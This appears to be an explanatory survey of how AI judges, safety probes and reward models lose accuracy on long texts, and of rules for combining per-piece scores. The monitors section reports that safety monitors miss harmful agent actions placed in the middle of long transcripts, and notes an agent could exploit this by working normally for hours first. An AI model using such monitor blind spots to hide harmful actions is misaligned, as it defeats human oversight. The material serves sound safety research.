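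Wang and colleagues then had seven language models translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Most translations became sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because the models left out sentences or added new ones. One model began to summarize the book instead of translating it. Only Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly stable, and it improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens. The metric always scored short matched passages, so the drop probably reflects worse translations. If the metric had scored each piece whole, its own errors on long text might have caused the drop.

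### Monitors reading long transcripts

A transcript of a coding agent's work, including its commands and their results, often exceeds 500,000 tokens, but tests of monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested whether this gap matters, using Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors. "Context rot" means the loss of accuracy on longer inputs, which Hong, Troynikov and Huber had measured on deliberately simple tasks in *Context Rot* (2025).

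Each monitor read a transcript and judged whether it contained harmful actions. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts until each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They then tested the monitors on two kinds of harmful transcripts. They made the easier kind by inserting an obviously harmful command into an ordinary session. They made the harder kind by taking sessions with a subtly dangerous action and adding harmless sessions before them or on both sides.

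When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the subtle actions, all three monitors missed those actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. A ratio can be large because the original miss rate was low, as when a monitor goes from missing 1% to missing 30%, so the ratios are weak evidence of which monitor is best. None of the monitors caught every obvious command in the long transcripts.

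Actions in the middle were the hardest to find. A monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of subtle actions when 500,000 tokens came before the action and 100,000 came after it. The detection rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. An agent that intended harm could exploit this by working normally for hours first.

Martin and Roger tried several repairs:

- They ran the monitor repeatedly as the transcript grew, so that a harmful action was sometimes near the end of what the monitor read. This caught more of the actions. Every extra check is also another chance of a false alarm, as it is for guards that check a reply after every chunk, and the study measured false alarms only roughly.
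- They inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions each time the agent used a tool. Detection of the obvious commands improved, but detection of subtle actions with 300,000 tokens on each side did not.
- They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with inserted commands. It became much better at finding very similar commands and showed no clear gain on the subtle actions. It had probably learned to notice commands that look out of place, which is much easier than following a long session.

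### Why accuracy drops, and how to find the cause

A long text can exceed what the judge's software accepts. It can also fit and still be longer than anything the judge handled in training. Or the judge could assess every passage correctly but doesn't examine them all. Cutting the text into pieces gets around all of these problems, so a gain from cutting, like the one for the first NLI model, doesn't reveal the cause. Other tests can:

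| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hard input limit | Replace everything beyond the suspected limit with nonsense | The score doesn't change at all, or the software rejects both versions |
| Unfamiliar length | Lengthen a short text with blank filler that the judge can ignore | Accuracy falls although there is nothing more to examine |
| Limited attention or effort | Keep the whole text but ask about one passage at a time | The judge finds errors that it had missed |

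Hard limits on input length are the easiest problem to detect, but an average score can hide them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on picking the better of two answers about a long text. Two of the judges, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, were right about 46% of the time overall. Both accept at most 32,000 tokens, and the test counted the items they rejected as errors. On the items they accepted, d1-ultra was right 74% of the time and Decision-1 was right 70% of the time.

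A judge can become less accurate on texts much shorter than the longest it accepts. In the same test, a small model called Kev-4B, which accepts up to 65,536 tokens, was right on 78% of items of about 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by roughly 20 points at 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% up to 64,000 tokens. There were fewer than 60 items at each length, so the size of Kev-4B's drop is uncertain.

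Unfamiliar length is a likely reason for drops of this kind. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of short answers about a document. Most did well when the document had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one was almost always right. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than half the time, and at 128,000 tokens, one model scored 0% on one task. Guessing would give 50%, so it doesn't explain scores far below that. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often stopped using the required answer format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation.

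Standard techniques for extending a model's input length helped a little on long texts but made one judge worse on short ones. Tang and colleagues got better results by having a strong model judge the answers from the relevant passages alone, then putting the rest of the document back and training on the long version with the same verdict. After this and a further round of training, that judge's average score rose from 27.5% to 43.7%. Guessing gives 37.5% on this benchmark, so the judge was still far from reliable.

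A gain from training on long examples doesn't prove that unfamiliar length was the cause, because the training may also teach a judge to search harder or, as with the translation judges, to write longer lists. Tests with blank filler isolate the effect of length better. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five language models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance on longer inputs, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information. Distraction can't explain the loss, because it remained when the filler was blank space and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the models could use only the relevant text. The tasks were mathematics, question answering and coding, so it is still unknown how much of the loss carries over to judging.

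The monitors of Martin and Roger look more like a case of limited attention. They accepted the full transcripts, and they recognized the obvious commands when the transcript ended right after them. If total length were the only problem, it wouldn't matter whether the action came in the middle or at the end. The length of the answer can't be the cause either, because the verdict was a single word for every transcript.

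Focus-sentence prompting applies the same test to translation. The input is as long as before, yet the judges found errors they had previously missed, so input length can't have been the main obstacle for texts of this size. They may have skipped some sentences, or they may have noticed the errors and left them off the list. Asking for a one-word answer on whether the document contains a serious error would be one way to find out. Domhan and Zhu did ask for an overall score, and it was no more reliable on long texts, but the judge gave it only after listing the errors, so an incomplete list could have distorted the score too.

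## Combining many small scores into one verdict

If a text is too long for a judge, the judge can score it in pieces, and a formula then combines the scores into a verdict. That verdict can be wrong even when every piece has the right score. Laban and colleagues averaged the scores of a summary's sentences, so a summary with two well-supported sentences and one unsupported one scored 0.67. With 29 equally well-supported sentences instead of two, it would have scored 0.95.

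Averaging the scores makes a fixed amount of harm count for less as the text gets longer. Taking the highest score avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts.

### Dilution under a mean

Suppose a judge scores each piece of a text for harm, and gives harmful pieces h on average and harmless ones b. If k of the n pieces are harmful, the expected mean is

b + (k/n)(h − b).

Suppose a text has n pieces, k of them harmful, and the software scores harmful pieces h on average and the others b. The mean score is then about b + k(h − b)/n, so the harm raises it less as n grows. If the software flags texts whose mean is above a threshold τ, it will typically miss the harm in any text with more than k(h − b)/(τ − b) pieces. With h = 0.9, b = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, it will typically miss ten harmful pieces in a text of more than 80.

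Lowering the threshold for long texts helps only up to a point. If the scores of harmless pieces vary independently with standard deviation s, the mean of n pieces varies by s/√n. Measured in these units, the harm raises the mean by

k(h − b) / (s√n).

With 100 harmful pieces and s = 0.2, that is 4 standard deviations in a text of 10,000 pieces, which is easy to detect, but only 0.4 in a text of 900,000. Detection is probably harder in real texts, because harmless texts also differ in subject, and those differences don't average out with length.

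### False alarms under a maximum

Under a maximum, the software flags a text if any piece scores above the threshold. Harmless padding can't lower the highest score, so nothing is diluted, but every harmless piece is another chance of a false alarm. If each has a probability p of causing one, independently of the others, a harmless text of n pieces escapes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(false alarm on the whole text) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

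The table shows both effects, using the scores above for the mean and p = 0.1% for the maximum.

| Pieces in the text | Mean score with ten harmful pieces | Chance that a maximum flags a harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.180 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.108 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 99.995% |

An operator can raise the threshold so that fewer harmless texts are flagged. To flag only 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 pieces, the operator must reduce p, the chance of flagging a single harmless piece, to about 1 in 100,000. At a threshold that strict, the judge will miss the less blatant harmful pieces.

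A related rule, noisy-or, treats each score as a probability and computes the chance that at least one piece is harmful. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) calls it more principled in general than taking the maximum. But noisy-or can cause a false alarm by combining many small scores, while the maximum causes one only if at least one score is badly wrong. For example, a thousand pieces that each score 0.001 give a verdict of 0.63 under noisy-or and 0.001 under the maximum.

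### When false alarms cluster

The formula for the maximum assumes the pieces are independent, but pieces of the same text share an author, a subject and a vocabulary. If a judge wrongly flags exactly one sentence in every hundred-sentence article, taking the maximum flags every article. If the same number of errors fell independently, it would flag 63% of the articles. If the errors were concentrated in a few articles, with every sentence flagged, it would flag 1%.

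Clustering therefore reduces the number of texts wrongly flagged. But the texts that are still wrongly flagged probably have something in common, such as being about computer security, so the same people may be flagged repeatedly.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from Reflection AI's probe for AI agents. The researchers divided agents' sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and counted a session as flagged if any chunk's score crossed the threshold. In wholly harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.80% of chunks and 5.44% of sessions. The paper's other figures imply about 13 chunks per harmless session. If chunks were flagged independently, about 10% of those sessions would be flagged. The clustering of flagged chunks within sessions probably explains part of the difference,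 and variation in session length explains some too.

In sessions that contained harm somewhere, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless. When the team read these chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed, so false positives may be less strongly clustered than this rate suggests.

Alfano and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting flagged sessions instead of flagged chunks, because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. This accounts for how false flags accumulate over a session, if the sessions in use are about the same length as those used to set the threshold, whose median was about 19,000 tokens. The probe also did well on much longer sessions, flagging only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions that ran to as many as a million tokens. Taking the maximum score can therefore work on long texts if harmless chunks very rarely look harmful.

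They also compared training the same kind of probe with one label per chunk and with one label per session. The scores below measure how well the probe ranks harmful items above harmless ones when few false alarms are allowed (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Training unit | Ranking chunks of the agent's work | Ranking whole sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Session | 0.614 | 0.958 |

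Each probe did best on the unit it was trained on. The probe trained on chunks was only slightly worse than the other at scoring whole sessions, but the probe trained on sessions was poor at locating the harm. Two repetitions with other training settings gave the same pattern.

### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested several aggregation rules on much longer texts. The probes had to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

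The team trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn conversations. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the team surrounded short requests with public code until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, so the correct label for the whole prompt depended on one short passage.

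Each training label covered a whole prompt, but a probe computes a score sⱼ for every token j. Some probes also learn an importance aⱼ, which determines how much the token counts. The main rules for combining the scores were:

| Rule | Score of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sⱼ |
| Attention | Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ) |
| Maximum | the highest sⱼ |
| Rolling window | the highest value of Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ) over any ten consecutive tokens |

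Every probe except the mean does this with several sets of scores, called heads, and adds up the results. There are usually ten heads.

The rolling window is a compromise between averaging over the whole prompt and taking the maximum over single tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a version with plain averages, and the Gemini team added the attention weights. With plain averages, a window with one stray token that scores 10 and nine that score zero gets a 1, while a window of ten tokens that each score 5 gets a 5. A maximum over single tokens would rank the stray token higher. Harmless text can dilute the harm only within a ten-token window, however long the prompt is. But longer prompts contain more windows, so false alarms can still accumulate.

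### Results on long prompts

The team chose each probe's threshold on short prompts only. It also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. These are the main results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a judge for comparison:

| Judge | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
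| Mean, linear | 0.5% | 99.13% | 13.69% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 9.98% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 9.40% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 43.97% | 0.0% | 8.35% |
| Maximum | 7.76% | 0.4% | 15.31% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% | 9.51% |
| Rolling window (the team's choice) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.58% |

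The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, as the formula for dilution predicts. It caught most short attacks, so it had learned to recognize them.

On long prompts, the attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks and raised no false alarms. With thresholds that put less weight on missed attacks, it missed 92.21% and again raised no false alarms. The paper is therefore wrong to say that attention weighting causes "overtriggering on long contexts", meaning too many false alarms. Dilution, which the paper mentions a few lines later, fits these results.

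Attention postpones dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a prompt has 100 harmful tokens, each with an importance 5 higher than that of the other tokens, so that each counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much. The harmful tokens get 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 5,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000. To get half the weight in the longer prompt, they would need an importance about 9 higher than that of the other tokens, and training only on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large difference. This may be why adding long prompts to the training data worked so well.

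Changing only the formula for combining scores reversed the type of error. The team trained probes with attention weights, then took the maximum score when running them. These probes missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

Training with the maximum from the start reduced the false alarm rate to 7.76%, but the rate was still 82.14% for the version with 20 heads. If tokens were independent, an average of roughly one false spike per 520,000 tokens would be enough to flag about 82% of 900,000-token prompts. The extra heads may add more chances for a spike. However, the results of probes that used a maximum varied a lot with their random starting point, so the difference between the two versions may be partly luck.

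The rolling-window probe kept both errors low. It flagged 0.7% of harmless short coding prompts and 1.23% of the long ones, which the team built from the same kind of request. If each stretch as long as a short prompt had an independent 0.7% chance of being flagged, the probe would flag about half of all prompts a hundred times as long. The false alarms probably depend mostly on the request, and ordinary code rarely causes any.

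The exact ranking of the better judges is uncertain. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the test probably had 231 such prompts. If so, the rolling-window probe missed seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14. The team found no significant difference between its best probes.

The overall error score can also dilute a failure on one kind of test, because it is a weighted average over nine kinds. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had an overall error of 3.53%. The ten-head maximum probe missed only 0.4% of them but had a higher overall error, 5.35%, because of its false alarms. An operator who expects long attacks would need to look at each test separately.

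### Long training data or a second judge

Training on long prompts gave the attention probe an overall error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, but required 22 times the computing resources. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. A better formula achieved nearly the same result without the extra computation.

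Another probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that uses maxima. This probe had an overall error of 2.53% and missed 4.76% of long attacks. It was trained only on short prompts, and the paper presents the result as a success for that approach. However, the search also used some long prompts to choose between designs, which could have favored those that use maxima.

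A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model judge. The team therefore also combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the software accepts the prompt.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the software treats the prompt as an attack.
3. If the score is in between, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

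The cascade had a lower overall error than either judge alone when Flash decided about 8% of cases, although the margins of error overlap. An appendix gives Flash's share as about 3%. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

A cascade helps only if the probe gives uncertain scores to the prompts it misclassifies. Dilution makes this less likely because it gives a long attack almost the same score as harmless text. If that score is below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends the prompt to the language model.

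### What the better formula did not solve

The conversations in the multi-turn tests start harmlessly or ambiguously and become openly malicious over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of these attacks and flagged 11.48% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. Other judges mostly traded one error for the other:

| Judge | Multi-turn attacks missed | Similar harmless conversations flagged |
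|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Rolling window | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 5.41% | 75.41% |

Training the probe on more multi-turn attacks might help more than changing the formula for combining scores, which is probably not the main obstacle. The Gemini team didn't test this. A language model's activations at each token already reflect the earlier text, so a probe's score for the last turn can depend on the first. But the probe has to learn what escalation looks like, and it had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from. Passing doubtful conversations to Flash can't fully solve the problem, because Flash makes errors too.

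The rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised by rewriting them as part of a story. The probe processed only user messages, so the study doesn't measure how well these rules detect harm in a model's replies.

### Which part-whole relation each rule assumes

Taking the maximum score suits texts where one bad part makes the whole text bad, such as a post with one slur or a million tokens of code with one request for malware. The rolling window suits nearly the same texts, except that the bad part should be a short passage instead of a single token.

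Taking the mean of the scores is right when the verdict depends on a proportion, such as whether a document is mostly in French. Doubling the document's length with the same mix of languages shouldn't change the answer. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) deals with a similar case, in which experts label an image of cells by what most of the cells show. Its rule, noisy-and, computes the mean and switches from negative to positive around a learned threshold.

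Sometimes the amount of high-scoring text matters, regardless of its proportion of the whole. Averaging only the K highest scores comes closer to measuring that amount, since several pieces must score high for the average to be high. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes this way to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. They averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that a few technical terms in a harmless expert discussion would be less likely to trigger an alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, their method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than earlier probes.

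A single stray token can still satisfy the requirement for several windows. The windows move forward one token at a time, so that token is in 16 of them and can raise all eight of the highest scores. Some of the gain may come from another change, a training penalty for uneven scores on harmless text.

Attention has no built-in assumption about how the parts determine the verdict. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that attention weights don't have to follow the principle that one bad part is enough. The probe has to learn how the parts relate to the verdict from its training data, and the Gemini results show that what it learns on short prompts may not hold on long ones.

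The rule that matches how the pieces determine the label of the whole isn't always the best one for training. Under a maximum, only the highest-scoring piece affects what the judge learns from an example. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), which is about detecting sounds in recordings, warns that a judge trained this way can easily miss other occurrences of the same sound. It also cites earlier work in which a mean did better than a maximum, even though a maximum matches the labels, since a recording contains a sound if any moment of it does.

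For a proof, in which every step must be correct, the usual choices are the minimum or the product of the step scores.

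## Turning one verdict on a solution into scores for its steps

Taking the minimum or the product requires a score for every step, but most datasets have no step labels. In mathematics, software can easily compare a final answer with the known one, but someone who understands the problem has to judge whether each step follows from the previous ones. Developers therefore often have only one outcome label per solution but want a judge that scores steps, so the training unit is larger than the scoring unit.

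### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a reward model on outcome labels, while process supervision trains it on a label for each step. An early study found that the two worked about equally well on grade-school mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared them on harder competition problems. They had people mark the steps of a GPT-4 model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

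The labelers stopped at the first wrong step. For a correct solution, the step labels therefore contain the same information as a single label marking every step as right. For an incorrect solution, the only extra information is the location of the first mistake. This made the comparison with outcome labels simpler, but it left the steps after the first mistake unlabeled.

The team tested each reward model by having it pick one of many solutions to each problem and checking the final answer. The process reward model's pick had the correct final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of the outcome-trained model. On 234 questions from newer exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8%, and a majority vote (taking the most common final answer) 61.3%.

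These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Step labels worked best, followed by a single label per solution from the large model, and then by a check of the final answer. The gap between the last two probably comes from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check marks as correct. Neither kind of whole-solution label shows where a mistake is.

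### Monte Carlo labels

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them from outcomes instead. The Monte Carlo method, named after the casino because it relies on random sampling, works like this:

1. Cut a solution off after some step.
2. Have a language model finish it several times from there.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Use the share of right answers as the step's label (a soft label), or call the step correct if enough of the answers are right (a hard label).

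With enough continuations, the soft label approaches

V = P(the final answer is right, given the text so far and the model that continues it).

This is a forecast of success, like the expected quality of an unfinished answer, and the formula doesn't measure whether the step is true. Suppose the problem is to find the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in two hours and another 60 km in one hour. A solution begins, "The average of 90 and 60 is 75, so the answer is 75 km/h." That step is wrong, but the next one may be, "Check: 240 km in three hours is 80 km/h." The table shows invented results for eight continuations. One right answer among them is enough for a hard label of "correct".

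| Step | Is it right? | Right final answers | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The total distance is 240 km." | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | correct |
| "The average of 90 and 60 is 75, so the answer is 75 km/h." | No | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | correct |
| A sound opening to a very hard problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | wrong |

The wrong step counts as correct because the model sometimes repairs it, and the correct opening counts as wrong because the model can't finish the problem. A stronger model would repair more mistakes and finish more hard problems, so both labels would change even though the steps stayed the same.

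If each continuation succeeds with probability v, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)⁸, which is 83% for v = 0.2. A mistake that the model repairs a fifth of the time and a sound step that it can use only a fifth of the time are therefore equally likely to get a given label. Sampling more continuations makes the estimate of v more precise but doesn't distinguish the two cases.

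### What the Qwen team found

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the results Alibaba's Qwen team got with this method. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. In one test, the model picked the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there was none. The F1 score for ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions it accepts, rather than of the usual precision and recall.

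| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Locating errors (average F1) | Right answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were far better for locating errors, with less than a third of the data, but they were the worst for picking answers. The human-labeled solutions came from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, so the solutions differed as well as the labels. The top two rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same solutions. There too, the Monte Carlo labels were worse for locating errors and slightly better for picking answers.

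The reversal in picking answers is weak evidence by itself. Monte Carlo's one-point lead over human labels is an average over seven test sets, and more than two thirds of it comes from one of them. A majority vote got 66.2%, more than any of the three. The difference in locating errors is much larger and depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school problems, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the Monte Carlo model found 12% of the errors and accepted 54% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on human labels found 30% and accepted 86%.

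The reward model rejected nearly half of the sound solutions to hard problems, as one would expect if the labels measure the chance of success. When a problem is hard, continuations fail even after a sound step, and the model learns to give such steps low scores. Monte Carlo labels can also err in the other direction. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of such labels, accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the errors.

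Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test rewards. Language models often reach a right answer through a wrong step, especially on hard problems. If a judge detects the wrong step and lowers the solution's score, the answer-picking test counts this as a mistake. The team tested process reward models on the ProcessBench cases with a right answer and a wrong step. The model trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them on average, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in 3.8%.

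Models that do about equally well on the answer-picking test can differ widely in how well they locate errors, as one of the team's comparisons shows. An ordinary reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained to score complete solutions, picked the right answer 68.9% of the time. The team's best process reward model, of the same size, did so 69.3% of the time. But when the team used the ordinary model to score the solution cut off after each step, its F1 for locating errors was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the process reward model.

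### Low scores on the final step

The team also checked which step process reward models score lowest. Four open models from other developers gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of the solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines a solution's overall score when the software takes the minimum or product of the step scores. These models therefore often chose between solutions by judging the answer, much as an outcome-trained model would. The team's own models gave the final step the lowest score much less often.

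Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers tuning their models to pick right answers. That may be part of the cause, but a judge that forecasts success would show the same pattern without that tuning. When a solution is heading for a wrong answer, a perfect forecast falls to zero by the time the answer appears, so its lowest value is at the end. A majority vote was wrong about a third of the time on the team's tests, so a large share of the solutions must have ended in a wrong answer. Forecasting could probably account for a good part of the 40%.

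To remove bad labels, the team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language model agreed on where the first error was. Qwen3Guard's onset labels were checked in a similar way. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these was about as good at locating errors as one trained on the language model's labels for all 860,000, so the filter mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, also trained with the filter, reached an F1 of 73.5. By then, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, had scored 87.9 with only a prompt.

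The team also tried requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before calling a step correct. Performance at both locating errors and picking answers got worse as the requirement rose. A stricter rule catches more of the mistakes that a model can repair, but it also marks more sound steps in hard problems as wrong, and the second effect probably outweighed the first.

### Product, minimum or last score

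Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the step scores. If each score pₜ is the probability that step t is correct, given that the earlier steps are, then

P(every step is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

The minimum is an upper bound on this probability, because a solution can't be more likely to be right than its most doubtful step. The bound is loose when small doubts add up. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. The minimum is 0.99, but the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

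The product of the step scores can penalize a solution for its length. Suppose one solution has 20 steps that each score 0.98, and another has four steps that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.7. Both products are about 0.67, while the minimum is 0.98 for the first solution and 0.7 for the second. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the two solutions should rank about equally, as they do under the product. But if the judge gives 0.98 to every step in which it finds no error, the longer solution's product is low only because it has more steps, and the minimum is the better choice.

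Neither rule suits Monte Carlo scores. Each of these is already a forecast for the complete solution, so multiplying them counts the same doubts several times. Here are two solutions with invented forecasts:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Solution B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

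Solution A looked unpromising at first but then solved the problem, and only the last score reflects that. Zhang and colleagues found that, for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, using the last score also picked right answers significantly more often in practice than using the product or the minimum. The product and the minimum did better for models trained on labels from people or from a language model. Their main comparison used the product for every model, so it probably understates how well the Monte Carlo model can pick answers.

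Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, commonly adds up the step scores. Emadi warns that a sum rewards solutions that are mostly right. In a small test of 50 solutions to grade-school problems, 16% had at least four fifths of their steps right but a wrong final answer. Training on the probability that every step is right would fix this, but the model would learn very little from long solutions. If 95% of steps are right, a slight improvement to every step of a 100-step solution changes this probability only 0.6% as much as it changes the sum. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the probability as the model improves.

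### How much an outcome reveals about an early step

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether step labels are needed at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study data in which each solution has only a total reward, equal to the sum of unknown rewards for its steps. They fit step scores whose sum matches the totals. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a model π that writes solutions, and Ĵ(π) the average according to the fitted scores. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

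|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of labeled solutions and |R| the number of scoring functions under consideration. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, between how often π gets there and how often the model that wrote the data did. The error grows with length, but only as a power of H, so outcome data can replace step data at a bounded cost as long as C is bounded too.

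This is surprising, because the total fixes only the sum of the step scores. Rashid and colleagues used the same fact to show that a reward model's prefix scores can be arbitrary. It helps here that different solutions pass through the same situations. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same intermediate result, after which either ending C or ending D can follow. If A with C is worth 5, B with C is worth 4, and A with D is worth 3, then B with D must be worth 2, even if nobody has tried it. The data don't determine how the 5 points are divided between A and C, but every division gives the same four totals.

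Emadi comes to a much more pessimistic result. Imagine a solution in which each step has a 5% chance of spoiling correct reasoning and a 5% chance of repairing spoiled reasoning. After 20 more steps, a solution that was right at the start is only 12 percentage points more likely to end up right than one that was wrong (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To tell from outcomes alone whether step t of H was good, one needs at least

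n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

solutions. Here ε is the tolerated error, Δ² measures how much the step changes the state of the solution, and η is the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step. In the example, η is 0.9² = 0.81, so a step 20 places earlier needs about 68 times as many solutions.

How serious this is depends almost entirely on η. With a million solutions and Δ² = 0.1, Emadi calculates that outcomes can reveal something about steps up to 110 places from the end if η is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. Emadi confirms the decay on artificial processes with a chosen η. The main results don't measure η for a language model, so they don't show how soon the signal fades in real solutions.

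The two papers disagree about assuming bounded coverage. Jia and colleagues need C to stay moderate as solutions get longer. Emadi argues that it grows exponentially in long processes where each step may fail. Suppose mistakes are never repaired and the model that wrote the data gets 90% of steps right. About 1 in 38,000 of its solutions is still correct after 100 steps, so C is about 38,000 for a model that makes no mistakes. If the model that wrote the data gets 99% of steps right, C is only 2.7.

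Coverage is also a problem when the situation is defined as the entire text so far, as it usually is for language models. Two different openings then never lead to the same situation, so A, B, C and D can no longer be recombined. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the coverage measure C essentially becomes a ratio for complete solutions. If a new model is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 100 steps, it is about 80 million times as likely to produce the complete solution.

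The papers also guarantee different things, so both can be right about the same process. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a model's average reward, which doesn't require knowing which step went wrong. Emadi asks whether one particular step was good. If the quality of an early step is almost impossible to detect from the outcomes, that step also has almost no effect on them, at least while the same model writes the rest. Misjudging it therefore matters little to someone who only wants more right answers, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound.

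According to Emadi, sampling more continuations from the same text doesn't help much, because they tend to succeed or fail together. On grade-school problems their correlation was about 0.49, so no number of them is worth more than about two independent ones. Labeling a few intermediate steps helps more, because each step then only has to affect the result at the next label. If a solution has 100 steps and an outcome carries information about the 32 steps before it, three evenly spaced intermediate labels are enough to cover every step.

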